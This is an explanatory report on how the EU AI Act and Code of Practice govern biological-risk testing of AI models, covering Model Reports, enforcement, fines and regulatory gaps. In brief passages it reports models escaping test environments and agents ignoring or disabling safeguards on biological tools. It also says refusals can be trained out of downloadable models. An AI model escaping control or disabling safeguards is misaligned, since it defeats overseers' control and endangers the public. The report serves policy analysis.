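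All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and several judged their risks relative to competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such frameworks are more useful for a company's internal work than for holding it to account, because outsiders can't predict what it will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

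Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI based their scores on whether a document contained a commitment, so a company with careful but undocumented practices would score badly. They did not assess the quality of the commitments or whether companies acted on them. The review also predates the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and the Commission's enforcement powers. SaferAI has a stake in the question because it belongs to the consortium that will help the AI Office write thresholds.

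The difficulty remains in the 2026 policy, in which Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a candid admission for a voluntary policy, but Anthropic has also signed the Code, and the admission is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable. Someone could in principle measure whether a team with a model does as well as a team with a leading specialist, but the world has only a few hundred such specialists, and recruiting enough of them for a trial would be very difficult.

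The companies' best reply is that fixed scores soon become outdated. Anthropic gave this reason in 2024 when it stopped naming its tests in advance. It said that its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical, and that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. The Virology Capabilities Test supports this argument. Suppose a regulator had decided in early 2025 to require special restrictions on the sale of any model scoring above the virologists' average. OpenAI's o3 was already well above that level, and scores have risen since, so the regulator would have had to restrict all the leading models or raise the limit, with no laboratory evidence to show which was right.

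This is a good argument against writing a test score into law, but it doesn't justify describing the capability vaguely. A provider could define tier 2 as doubling the chance that someone with a biology degree, a stated budget and six months completes a particular stage of the work. That definition would still make sense after every current benchmark had become useless. Before testing each model, the provider could record which tests it would use and which results would put the model in the tier. Choosing tests a few weeks ahead is much easier than choosing them for models that don't exist yet, and recording these decisions in advance would make an awkward result harder to explain away.

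Henry Papadatos, author of the AI Frontiers article and a co-author of the review, wants regulators eventually to set explicit limits on acceptable risk. He points to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which accepts fewer than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. He acknowledges that such limits are still hard to define for AI. Aircraft engineers can test components until they fail and check their estimates against millions of flights. A limit on the chance of a biological attack would instead rest on figures like those in the four-stage example, where dropping one assumption about independence raised the estimated risk fivefold.

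## What does the AI Office receive, and what can it do about a model?

Signatories of the Code set their own thresholds for biological risk and judge their own models against them. The AI Office checks that judgement mainly by reading the Model Report, which the provider must normally submit by the day of release. The provider can release the model without waiting for an answer. But if the report is unconvincing, the European Commission can demand more information, require stronger safeguards, order the model off the market or fine the provider.

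### Biological tests in the Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the European Commission's Code list the contents of the report. These are the parts that matter most for biological tests:

| Measure | What the provider must include |
|---|---|
| 7.2, reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, with the safety margin; the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail; how the company reached its decision, and whether outside evaluators influenced it |
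| 7.3, documentation | All test results relevant to understanding the risk; the tasks, methods, scoring and elicitation; comparisons with human baselines where they exist, and between model versions and settings; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation; the access and resources that the testers had; the safeguards and their limitations |
| 7.4, external reports | Any available reports by independent external evaluators and the reasons for choosing them, or an explanation of why the provider was exempt |

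The provider must report all relevant results, so it can't run the Virology Capabilities Test with three different settings and report only the lowest score. Measure 7.3 also calls for examples of the test material and details of elicitation. Developers' public reports were weak on both when researchers compared them with the STREAM standard in 2025.

The random samples help the AI Office check the answers behind a score. For example, GPT-6 Astra apparently refused or avoided 16 of the 60 questions in OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. If OpenAI drew five answers at random, there would be about an 80% chance of including at least one of these, so the office would probably notice the problem. It could more easily miss a rarer fault. If a grader marked 5% of a large set of answers wrongly, five samples would have only a 23% chance of including one of them. The office can ask for more samples, and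 about 60 would raise the chance to 95%, but someone there would still need to know enough biology to spot the mistake.

The provider must also list the conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For example, if it considers the risk acceptable because its model gives poor advice on assembling DNA, it must list an improvement in that advice, perhaps thanks to a new tool, as one such condition. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, which helps the AI Office judge whether the safety margin is wide enough.

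### What the provider can keep secret

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the provider require them. This exception could matter in biology because the Code's examples of evaluation methods include proxy tests for classified material, and a company that works on such tests with its own government may be unable to share everything it learns. The Code doesn't specify what the AI Office should receive instead.

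The provider includes outside evaluators' reports in the Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. Strict confidentiality terms could therefore keep part of an outside biological assessment out of the report, though the Commission could still formally request the information from the provider.

The public may see much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and only to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective.

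The Code doesn't list dangerous biological knowledge as a separate reason for leaving something out, but a provider hardly needs one because it only has to publish a summary. There are good reasons to withhold the details, since a random sample from a test of hazardous knowledge might contain an answer an attacker wants, and a list of the requests a filter failed to stop would show people how to get past it. But if the summary also left out the scores and the number of attempts the model had, outside researchers couldn't judge whether a reassuring conclusion was justified.

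### A timetable for a release on 1 March 2027

Suppose a signatory notified the Commission of its first model with systemic risk on 18 January 2027 and plans to place it on the market on Monday, 1 March.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Last day for the company to confirm its Framework |
| 22 February | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework, if the company confirmed it on 15 February |
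| 1 March | Release; the Model Report is due, or an interim report if the AI Office accepts a delay |
| 22 March | Last day for the full Model Report after a delay |
| 1 September | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
| 1 March 2028 | Last day for the yearly assessment of whether the Framework is still adequate |

The Framework is due by the earlier of its two deadlines. In this example, both fall on 15 February, four weeks after the notification and two weeks before the release. If the company had notified the Commission in October 2026, its Framework would have been due in November.

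A provider may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The provider must still send an interim report without delay, but this needs to contain only the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any material changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5), such as a new training method that other developers might copy. From 1 to 22 March, the public could be using the model while the AI Office had the company's justification but no full set of test results, no samples and no outside reports. The company must still have finished its full risk assessment before the release.

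Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. If the company wants to add a search tool in June that materially changes what the model can do, it has to repeat the assessment and complete the update before users get the tool. Events outside the company can also require an update, for instance if researchers develop a much better test or a similar model causes a serious incident. A new laboratory trial in which novices succeeded far more often than in 2025 would probably count too. In these cases the company must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define in days. The company must normally send the AI Office each update within five business days of confirming it.

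A provider must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. Under Measure 9.3, a signatory must normally report within five days if its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's parameters. The limit is ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. These periods start when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement. After a biological attack, it could take a long time for the provider to learn of this, because investigators would first have to find out who was responsible and what help they had used.

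### Does the AI Office approve models before release?

The AI Office does not license models. A signatory must send it a report, but may do so on the day of release or three weeks later, so the release can't depend on the office reading the report first.

The AI Office may be able to evaluate a model before release, because the two grounds for an evaluation in Article 92 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) don't depend on whether the model is already on the market. When the enforcement powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". But Article 92 doesn't require an evaluation before release or oblige the provider to postpone the launch until the office has finished. A company with no model on the EU market could also object that it isn't yet a provider, since the Act defines providers partly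 as those that place models on the market.

Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission can prevent a model from being made available on the market as an interim measure, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs urgent grounds, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

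For example, an employee might report that her company has skipped its biological tests and will launch the model next week. If she has documents to support this, the Commission could block the launch while it investigates. It would be harder to stop a company that had done every test properly but accepted a risk that the AI Office considers too high, because the Commission would first have to identify an apparent breach. Articles 93 and 101 of the Act, which deal with corrective measures and fines, don't mention interim measures, so a provider might also go to court to challenge the Commission's power to order them.

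Employees can send such reports anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains. Companies that build products on somebody else's model have their own complaints channel, which is not anonymous. The office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, so a member of the public can't use it to report a suspicion that a company neglected its biological tests.

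Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to give it access to models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, while the Commission had held four or five meetings about the model without getting access. OpenAI offered access to another model unprompted. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, expected answers to information requests and, where necessary, access to models to become mandatory in August. The Commission can now require access, but must still request it in each case.

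Virkkunen's later remarks also fit a system in which companies decide on releases themselves. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they hadn't tested enough.

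The AI Office can still influence a release through informal technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with providers since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as a first tool of choice. The office may use its formal powers where the dialogues aren't sufficient. A provider that learns a month before launch that the office doubts its virology results has a strong incentive to run more tests, even though it doesn't need the office's consent to launch.

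### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It can send these requests to any provider, including those that haven't signed the Code. The formal requirements are much the same as for requesting access to a model, and the Commission must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

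For biological evaluations, the Commission could ask for every transcript from a troubleshooting test, or for the scores of earlier versions of the model. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release, which in the example above means until at least March 2037. A provider could therefore have to explain its biological tests long after it stops selling the model.

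### Corrective measures

Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure where necessary and appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it may ask a provider:

- to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level;
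- to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission's power to demand compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54, which concern matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not to Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models and assess systemic risks. If a provider has skipped its biological tests, the Commission therefore can't simply use this power to order them. It could fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or test the model itself and then ask for safeguards.

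The Commission must evaluate a model before it can require better filters, but the article doesn't require an evaluation before a recall. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for the harsher measure. But the Commission would probably struggle to defend a recall in court if it hadn't examined the model, because it would have to show that the recall was necessary and that milder measures would not have been enough.

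During a structured dialogue with the AI Office, a provider may offer to reduce the risk, for example by limiting certain functions to vetted biologists. The Commission can then make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is probably the most likely outcome of a dispute over biological safeguards, because it is faster than a formal order and the provider knows best what it can change without making the model useless to researchers.

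### Fines

The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The fines of up to 7% mentioned in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* are the highest under the Act and don't apply to the duties of model providers.

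Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, fails to comply with an information request or answers it incorrectly, ignores a corrective measure, or refuses access to a model. A company that left its most worrying virology result out of a reply could therefore face a fine even if its model turned out to be harmless. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

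Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The provider can also see the documents the Commission relied on, apart from confidential passages. The Commission must normally impose the fine within five years of the end of the breach. Each new investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus the length of any court case. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

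These procedures make fines a slow way to respond to a dangerous model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt a company more than a single fine.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, probably on 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and should be well placed to know it as a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late if, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, the Commission had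 already sent requests to more than 30 companies.

One set of requests concerned safety and security, including external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists the office had asked the largest companies how they had used outside experts to test their models. A signatory's full answer should include biology, because the Code normally requires outside tests for each systemic risk.

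The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes it less obvious that companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can send either a simple request or a stricter request by formal decision about AI systems under its exclusive supervision. Companies may ignore a simple request about such a system, but they risk a fine if they answer with incorrect or misleading information.

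Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. If the AI Office based the August requests on Article 91, as Mondaq reports, answers were compulsory despite the title. The companies replied, according to Virkkunen, so no court has had to settle the point. In November 2026 the AI Office was still analysing their answers.

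### Has the AI Office acted on biological risk?

In its next known step, on 6 November 2026, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about loss-of-control incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The same weakness would affect reports of biological misuse, because a provider can't report a dangerous conversation that its monitoring has missed.

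By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had sent a request specifically about biological risk, or that it had evaluated, restricted or fined anyone over it. Virkkunen said in the autumn that current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, and that the use of powerful models to develop biological weapons was a more serious danger for the future. Anthropic found in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which suggests that this danger may be closer than her remark implies.

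The Commission is preparing to do more of its own testing. It is building secure environments to examine the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work. The AI Office's small staff may limit how much it can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organisation Pour Demain considers the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

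The AI Office has taken no public action on biology, but it may already have questioned a provider privately about its virology results. It treats Model Reports as confidential and prefers to begin with informal dialogues.

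## Which models with biological capabilities fall outside the rules?

The duty to test a model for biological risk depends on its legal status. A model that designs proteins may not count as general-purpose, however useful it would be to an attacker, and a model used only by its developer's staff may not count as placed on the market. The rules do cover large chatbots that operate biological software and large models that anyone can download. But a provider that tests such a model only in the form it releases can miss much of the risk.

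### Biological AI models

A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein sequences, rather than from text. The usual example in the debate about the EU rules is ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Such models can help biologists design vaccines and treatments, but critics fear they could help skilled attackers too. ESM3 can't explain why a yeast culture died, so the Virology Capabilities Test wouldn't measure what the model can do.

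Article 3(63) of the Act requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" but doesn't say how to measure it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use a rule of thumb that is easier to check, which counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

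That much computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, and recital 98 of the Act treats those two features as a sign of generality. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities.

A model that meets both criteria may still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. In exceptional cases, a model that does not meet both may still count if it is general enough. The first four models below are the Commission's examples.

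| Model | Training operations | Output | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Text | Likely |
| Language model with few abilities | 10²² | Text | No |
| Speech transcription model | 10²⁴ | Text | No, if it can do little else |
| Model of weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | Neither language nor images | No, if it can do little else |
| ESM3, largest version | About 10²⁴ | Proteins | Disputed |
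| ESM3, downloadable version | About 6.5 × 10²¹ (estimate) | Proteins | Disputed, with a weaker case |

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine how ESM3 could come under Article 55. The argument runs as follows:

1. ESM3 could make an attack easier. Qureshi and colleagues divide an attack into seven steps and judge that the model could plausibly help with four of them.
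2. Other developers can build ESM3 into many kinds of software, as the definition of a general-purpose model requires.
3. Even the smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, which is above the billion mentioned in recital 98.
4. ESM3 performs several distinct tasks, such as generating new protein sequences, predicting their structure and describing their function.
5. The Commission could then designate it as a model with systemic risk, even though its training took less than 10²⁵ operations. Annex XIII of the Act, which contains the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

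Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. ESM3 may not count as a general-purpose model, because the Act doesn't say whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough, and recital 99 gives only text, audio, images and video as examples of flexible output. The Commission's guidelines add a language criterion that makes it harder for ESM3 to qualify. If ESM3 isn't a general-purpose model, the Commission can't designate it as posing systemic risk, because the Act allows that designation only for general-purpose models.

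The claim that ESM3 would help an attacker is also uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues base it on their own reading of the model's documentation and acknowledge that they have no measurements to support it. Peppin and colleagues doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk.

Qureshi and colleagues probably also give the wrong computing figure for the smallest version, which anyone can download. They attribute 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to it. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one pass through the 771 billion tokens they mention would take 6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion, or about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. EvolutionaryScale would have had to run the model through the data about 165 times to reach the higher figure.

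*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives a much more plausible figure of about 10²⁴ for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If Hopkins is right, the downloadable version is below the Commission's computing threshold by a factor of about 15. That version also concerns Qureshi and colleagues the most, because an attacker could run it without the safety filters that EvolutionaryScale applies to the larger ones.

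Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the existing guidelines could cover biological models. She argues that protein sequences are a language and that the guidelines don't require the language to be human. The Commission counts computer code as text, which slightly supports her argument. But it chose language as a criterion because a model can use it to communicate and reason about almost anything, and protein sequences are far more limited. Even if the Commission accepted her reading, ESM3 might still be too narrow, because the Commission excludes transcription models that can do little else, even though they produce text.

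The dispute is therefore about whether a model can be general within a single field. Hopkins argues that ESM3 is, because it works across sequence, structure and function, and because researchers can feed its output into other biological models. A sceptic could answer that these are all tasks about proteins, and that linking narrow models together doesn't make any of them general. The Commission's example of a model of physical systems doesn't settle the dispute, because the Commission excludes such a model only if its tasks are narrow. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

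The Act also has research exemptions, but Hopkins argues that they cover only models developed solely for scientific research, and that the largest ESM3 doesn't qualify because it has commercial applications. This seems right for a model that a company offers to customers. EvolutionaryScale might claim the exemption for the downloadable version, which is free for academic use, but under the Act a company can place a model on the market without charging for it.

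A university laboratory that builds an equally capable model purely for research would have a stronger claim to fall outside the rules. When the Commission set its computing threshold, it disregarded several models that non-commercial groups had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But an attacker could do the same things with such a model, whatever the developer's reason for building it.

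Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could interpret generality broadly and designate ESM3. It could also revise its guidelines, either to drop the language criterion or to recognise generality within one field. The legislators could allow the Commission to designate dangerous models that aren't general-purpose. Finally, the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which don't currently list the parameters of biological models. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines. Hopkins would prefer guidance for all biological models, since a case-by-case approach would miss those that nobody brings to the AI Office's attention.

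An amendment would fit the problem best, because the concern is what these models could help someone do, rather than how many subjects they cover. But it would be slow, and legislators did not change Articles 51 to 55 when they amended the Act in July 2026.

Hopkins responds to the concern that regulation would hold back useful research by arguing that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the research exemption protects academic work. However, a broad exemption would also leave capable academic models untested.

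### Chatbots that operate biological AI models

A person who doesn't know how to use a protein model can ask a chatbot to operate it. Many biological tools require a user to prepare data in the right format, type commands and interpret technical output. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that agents can take over much of this work. Agents may also help experts by combining several tools into one process. In tests by Lee and colleagues at RAND, agents chose suitable tools and began to use them, which supports the concern about non-experts more than the concern about experts.

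The Forum's main point is that the combination may have capabilities that testers would miss if they tested the chatbot and the tool separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of biology graduates can complete a design task with a protein model alone and 3% with a chatbot alone, but 20% with a chatbot that operates the protein model. Separate tests would suggest two small risks, and even adding the results together would give only 5%.

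The European Commission says on its AI Act help pages that the rules for general-purpose models also apply to agents. Since tests under the Code must match expected use, a company that sells a research agent with a protein model attached has to test the two together.

The Code is less clear about a company that sells only the chatbot. A group with good programmers could connect the chatbot to a downloadable protein model, so the Code's rule on elicitation implies that a provider should test the combination if its risk scenarios include such a group. A provider whose scenarios include only beginners typing questions might skip this test, but that will become harder to defend as AI agents learn to set up the tools themselves.

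No provider can test every combination of tools. Twenty tools can form 6,840 sequences of three (20 × 19 × 18), and researchers keep publishing new tools. The Forum recommends considering at least how mature a tool is and how well the agent can operate it. A provider could start with the few tools that matter most in its risk scenarios and repeat the test when somebody releases a much better one.

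If the Act doesn't cover the protein model, only the chatbot's provider has a duty to assess the combination, but it has limited control over the tool, particularly if anyone can download it. Developers of biological tools can build in restrictions, but the Forum cites experiments suggesting that these are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. The Forum recommends safeguards at several points, including access limits, human review of risky work, and monitoring that follows an agent's actions across many steps instead of checking one message at a time.

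The Forum also wants testers to check whether agents can use published research to reproduce the functions of restricted tools. If they can, restricting the original tool would offer less protection than its developer expects. The Forum argues that no single organisation can manage these risks. Its members would benefit from sharing the burden, but they are right that a chatbot company can't recall a protein model that someone else has published.

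### Models that anyone can download

The exemptions for open-source models don't extend to models with systemic risk. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, so other models can go without biological testing, whether they are downloadable or closed.

Once a large downloadable model is released, users can switch off its filters, train away refusals or add new capabilities, and the developer can't see them do it. Zhang stresses that release is irreversible because the developer can't withdraw copies that other people already have. The Commission could order the provider to stop distributing the model, but that wouldn't delete existing copies.

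Evaluators testing a model before release therefore have to assume that its safeguards will fail. In the earlier example of a provider with a 40% threshold, good enough filters could have made a tier 2 model acceptable for public use. That doesn't work if users can run the model without the filters, so the decision depends almost entirely on what the model can do after fine-tuning has removed its refusals.

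The safety margin for a downloadable model also has to cover a longer period, because its developer has no control over which tools users will connect to it in three years' time, or how much better those users will be at getting results from it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, by contrast, can remove a search tool if it turns out to be dangerous.

According to Zhang, OpenAI assessed how well its gpt-oss models resisted tampering before it released them in August 2025. It found that the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below its closed frontier model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Leading Chinese open-weight models had comparable scores. OpenAI concluded in its report that the release could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk. It released the models anyway, which shows that evidence of some added risk doesn't by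 itself decide whether a model is released. A developer still has to judge how large the increase is and whether the benefits justify it.

Open models have considerable benefits. Researchers can study and adapt them, organisations can run them on their own computers, and control of the technology is less concentrated in a few companies. Open models also solve some of the problems outside evaluators face. Anyone can examine their internal computations without the developer's permission, and researchers can use the same version throughout an eight-week laboratory trial and repeat the experiment with it years later.

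A developer can also argue, as Beam's developer did, that its model adds little to what is already available, though many small increases can add up. The developer of the first open model to reach a new level of capability can't rely on this argument. Zhang cites estimates that open models lag behind the best closed ones by six months to a year. Providers' tests of closed models may therefore give some warning of what people will soon be able to download.

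For an open release, the attacker profile that Zhang recommends should include people who can modify the model. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that withholding the parameters of the most capable models is one of the strongest safeguards. But Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to withhold them, and the Code leaves that decision to the provider.

A developer can also clearly exclude distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission treats that company as the provider. This covers unauthorised products in the EU, but not an attacker who downloads the model elsewhere and starts an outbreak that crosses borders.

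### Companies that modify a model

The Commission's threshold for companies that modify a model is a third of the computation used to train the original. It is meant to identify changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training computation, the company uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

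A company above the threshold must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic risk. But removing a model's refusals or adding specialist biology knowledge can take far less computation. A training run of 10²¹ operations, one ten-thousandth of the 10²⁵ in this example, could make the model much more useful to an attacker, and the company that modified it would normally have no duty to test the result.

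The guidelines leave some room to deal with this, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model. The Commission could argue that a small modification did so, although a company that had relied on the published threshold would have grounds to object.

The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change the risk. This implies that the provider should consider smaller, foreseeable modifications in its own assessment, including the removal of refusals from a downloadable model.

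A different test could bring more modified models under the rules. *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission's research arm had published studies proposing behavioural tests for when a modified model counts as new. Such a test could compare biology scores before and after a modification, and so identify a change that uses little computation but has a large effect. It would take more resources than counting computation, and the company would have to run it before knowing whether it had any duties. It also wouldn't stop a malicious individual, who is unlikely to report to the AI Office whatever the threshold is.

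### Models used only inside a company

A developer may decide that a model with exceptional virology capabilities is too dangerous to release, but let its own scientists use it. An employee could still misuse the model, or a thief could steal it. It's unclear whether the Act would require the developer to test the model.

The main argument against coverage is that Article 55 imposes duties on providers, and the Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, also exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion.

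Other parts of the rules, however, suggest that the duties apply before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, placing on the market or use. The Code requires tests during development, and the Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run. One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duties as covering development only for models that companies later release. A company that never intends to release its model could then argue that it has no duties.

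*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reviews the arguments for and against covering models used inside the company that developed them, and calls the question open. In *All Governances Papers*, a collection of its policy work, Apollo Research argues that the Act covers many of these models. Frontier developers usually build them into systems for their staff. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider puts a system containing it into service, and Apollo considers internal use a form of putting into service. It reads Article 2(8) as exempting only work done before any deployment, internal or external. Apollo accepts that some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models, and it recognises a separate research exception in Article 2(6).

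That exception could matter a lot in biology, because a company could say that it uses its virology model only for scientific research, even if the model could do much more. The argument would be weaker for a general-purpose model that the company had also developed for other work.

The Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market when the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or when it affects people's rights in the EU. A company that relies on an unreleased model to design medicines it sells in Europe would therefore probably be covered, but a company whose scientists use such a model only for exploratory research might not be.

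The gap is also narrower because the Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. If a company has released one version in the EU and keeps a more capable one for its staff, the internal version is part of a model already on the market. The company would have to assess the internal version's risks too, subject to the transition period for older models. The uncertainty mainly concerns models from a new pre-training run from which the company has released nothing.

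The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 made the question more urgent. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that both companies voluntarily told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The Commission's willingness to ask about such incidents doesn't establish that the Act covers every unreleased model. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope.

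The closest thing to a recent official position is Virkkunen's statement that the rules cover the life cycle of models, quoted in Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report from October. This supports oversight before release, but she doesn't appear to have said whether the rules cover a model that its developer never intends to release.

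American state laws offer one possible remedy. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points to California, where large developers must assess the risks of using their models internally, and to a new Illinois law requiring annual outside audits. EU legislators could likewise make the duty to test depend on a model's training or internal use rather than its release. Embedded evaluators could also examine internal models, but only if the developer agreed or the law required it.

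Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a company that withholds a model because of its biology test results may have fewer legal duties than one that releases a similar model. Withholding the model is probably still safer for the public, but the company would have less reason to keep testing it, and the AI Office might never learn what the model can do.
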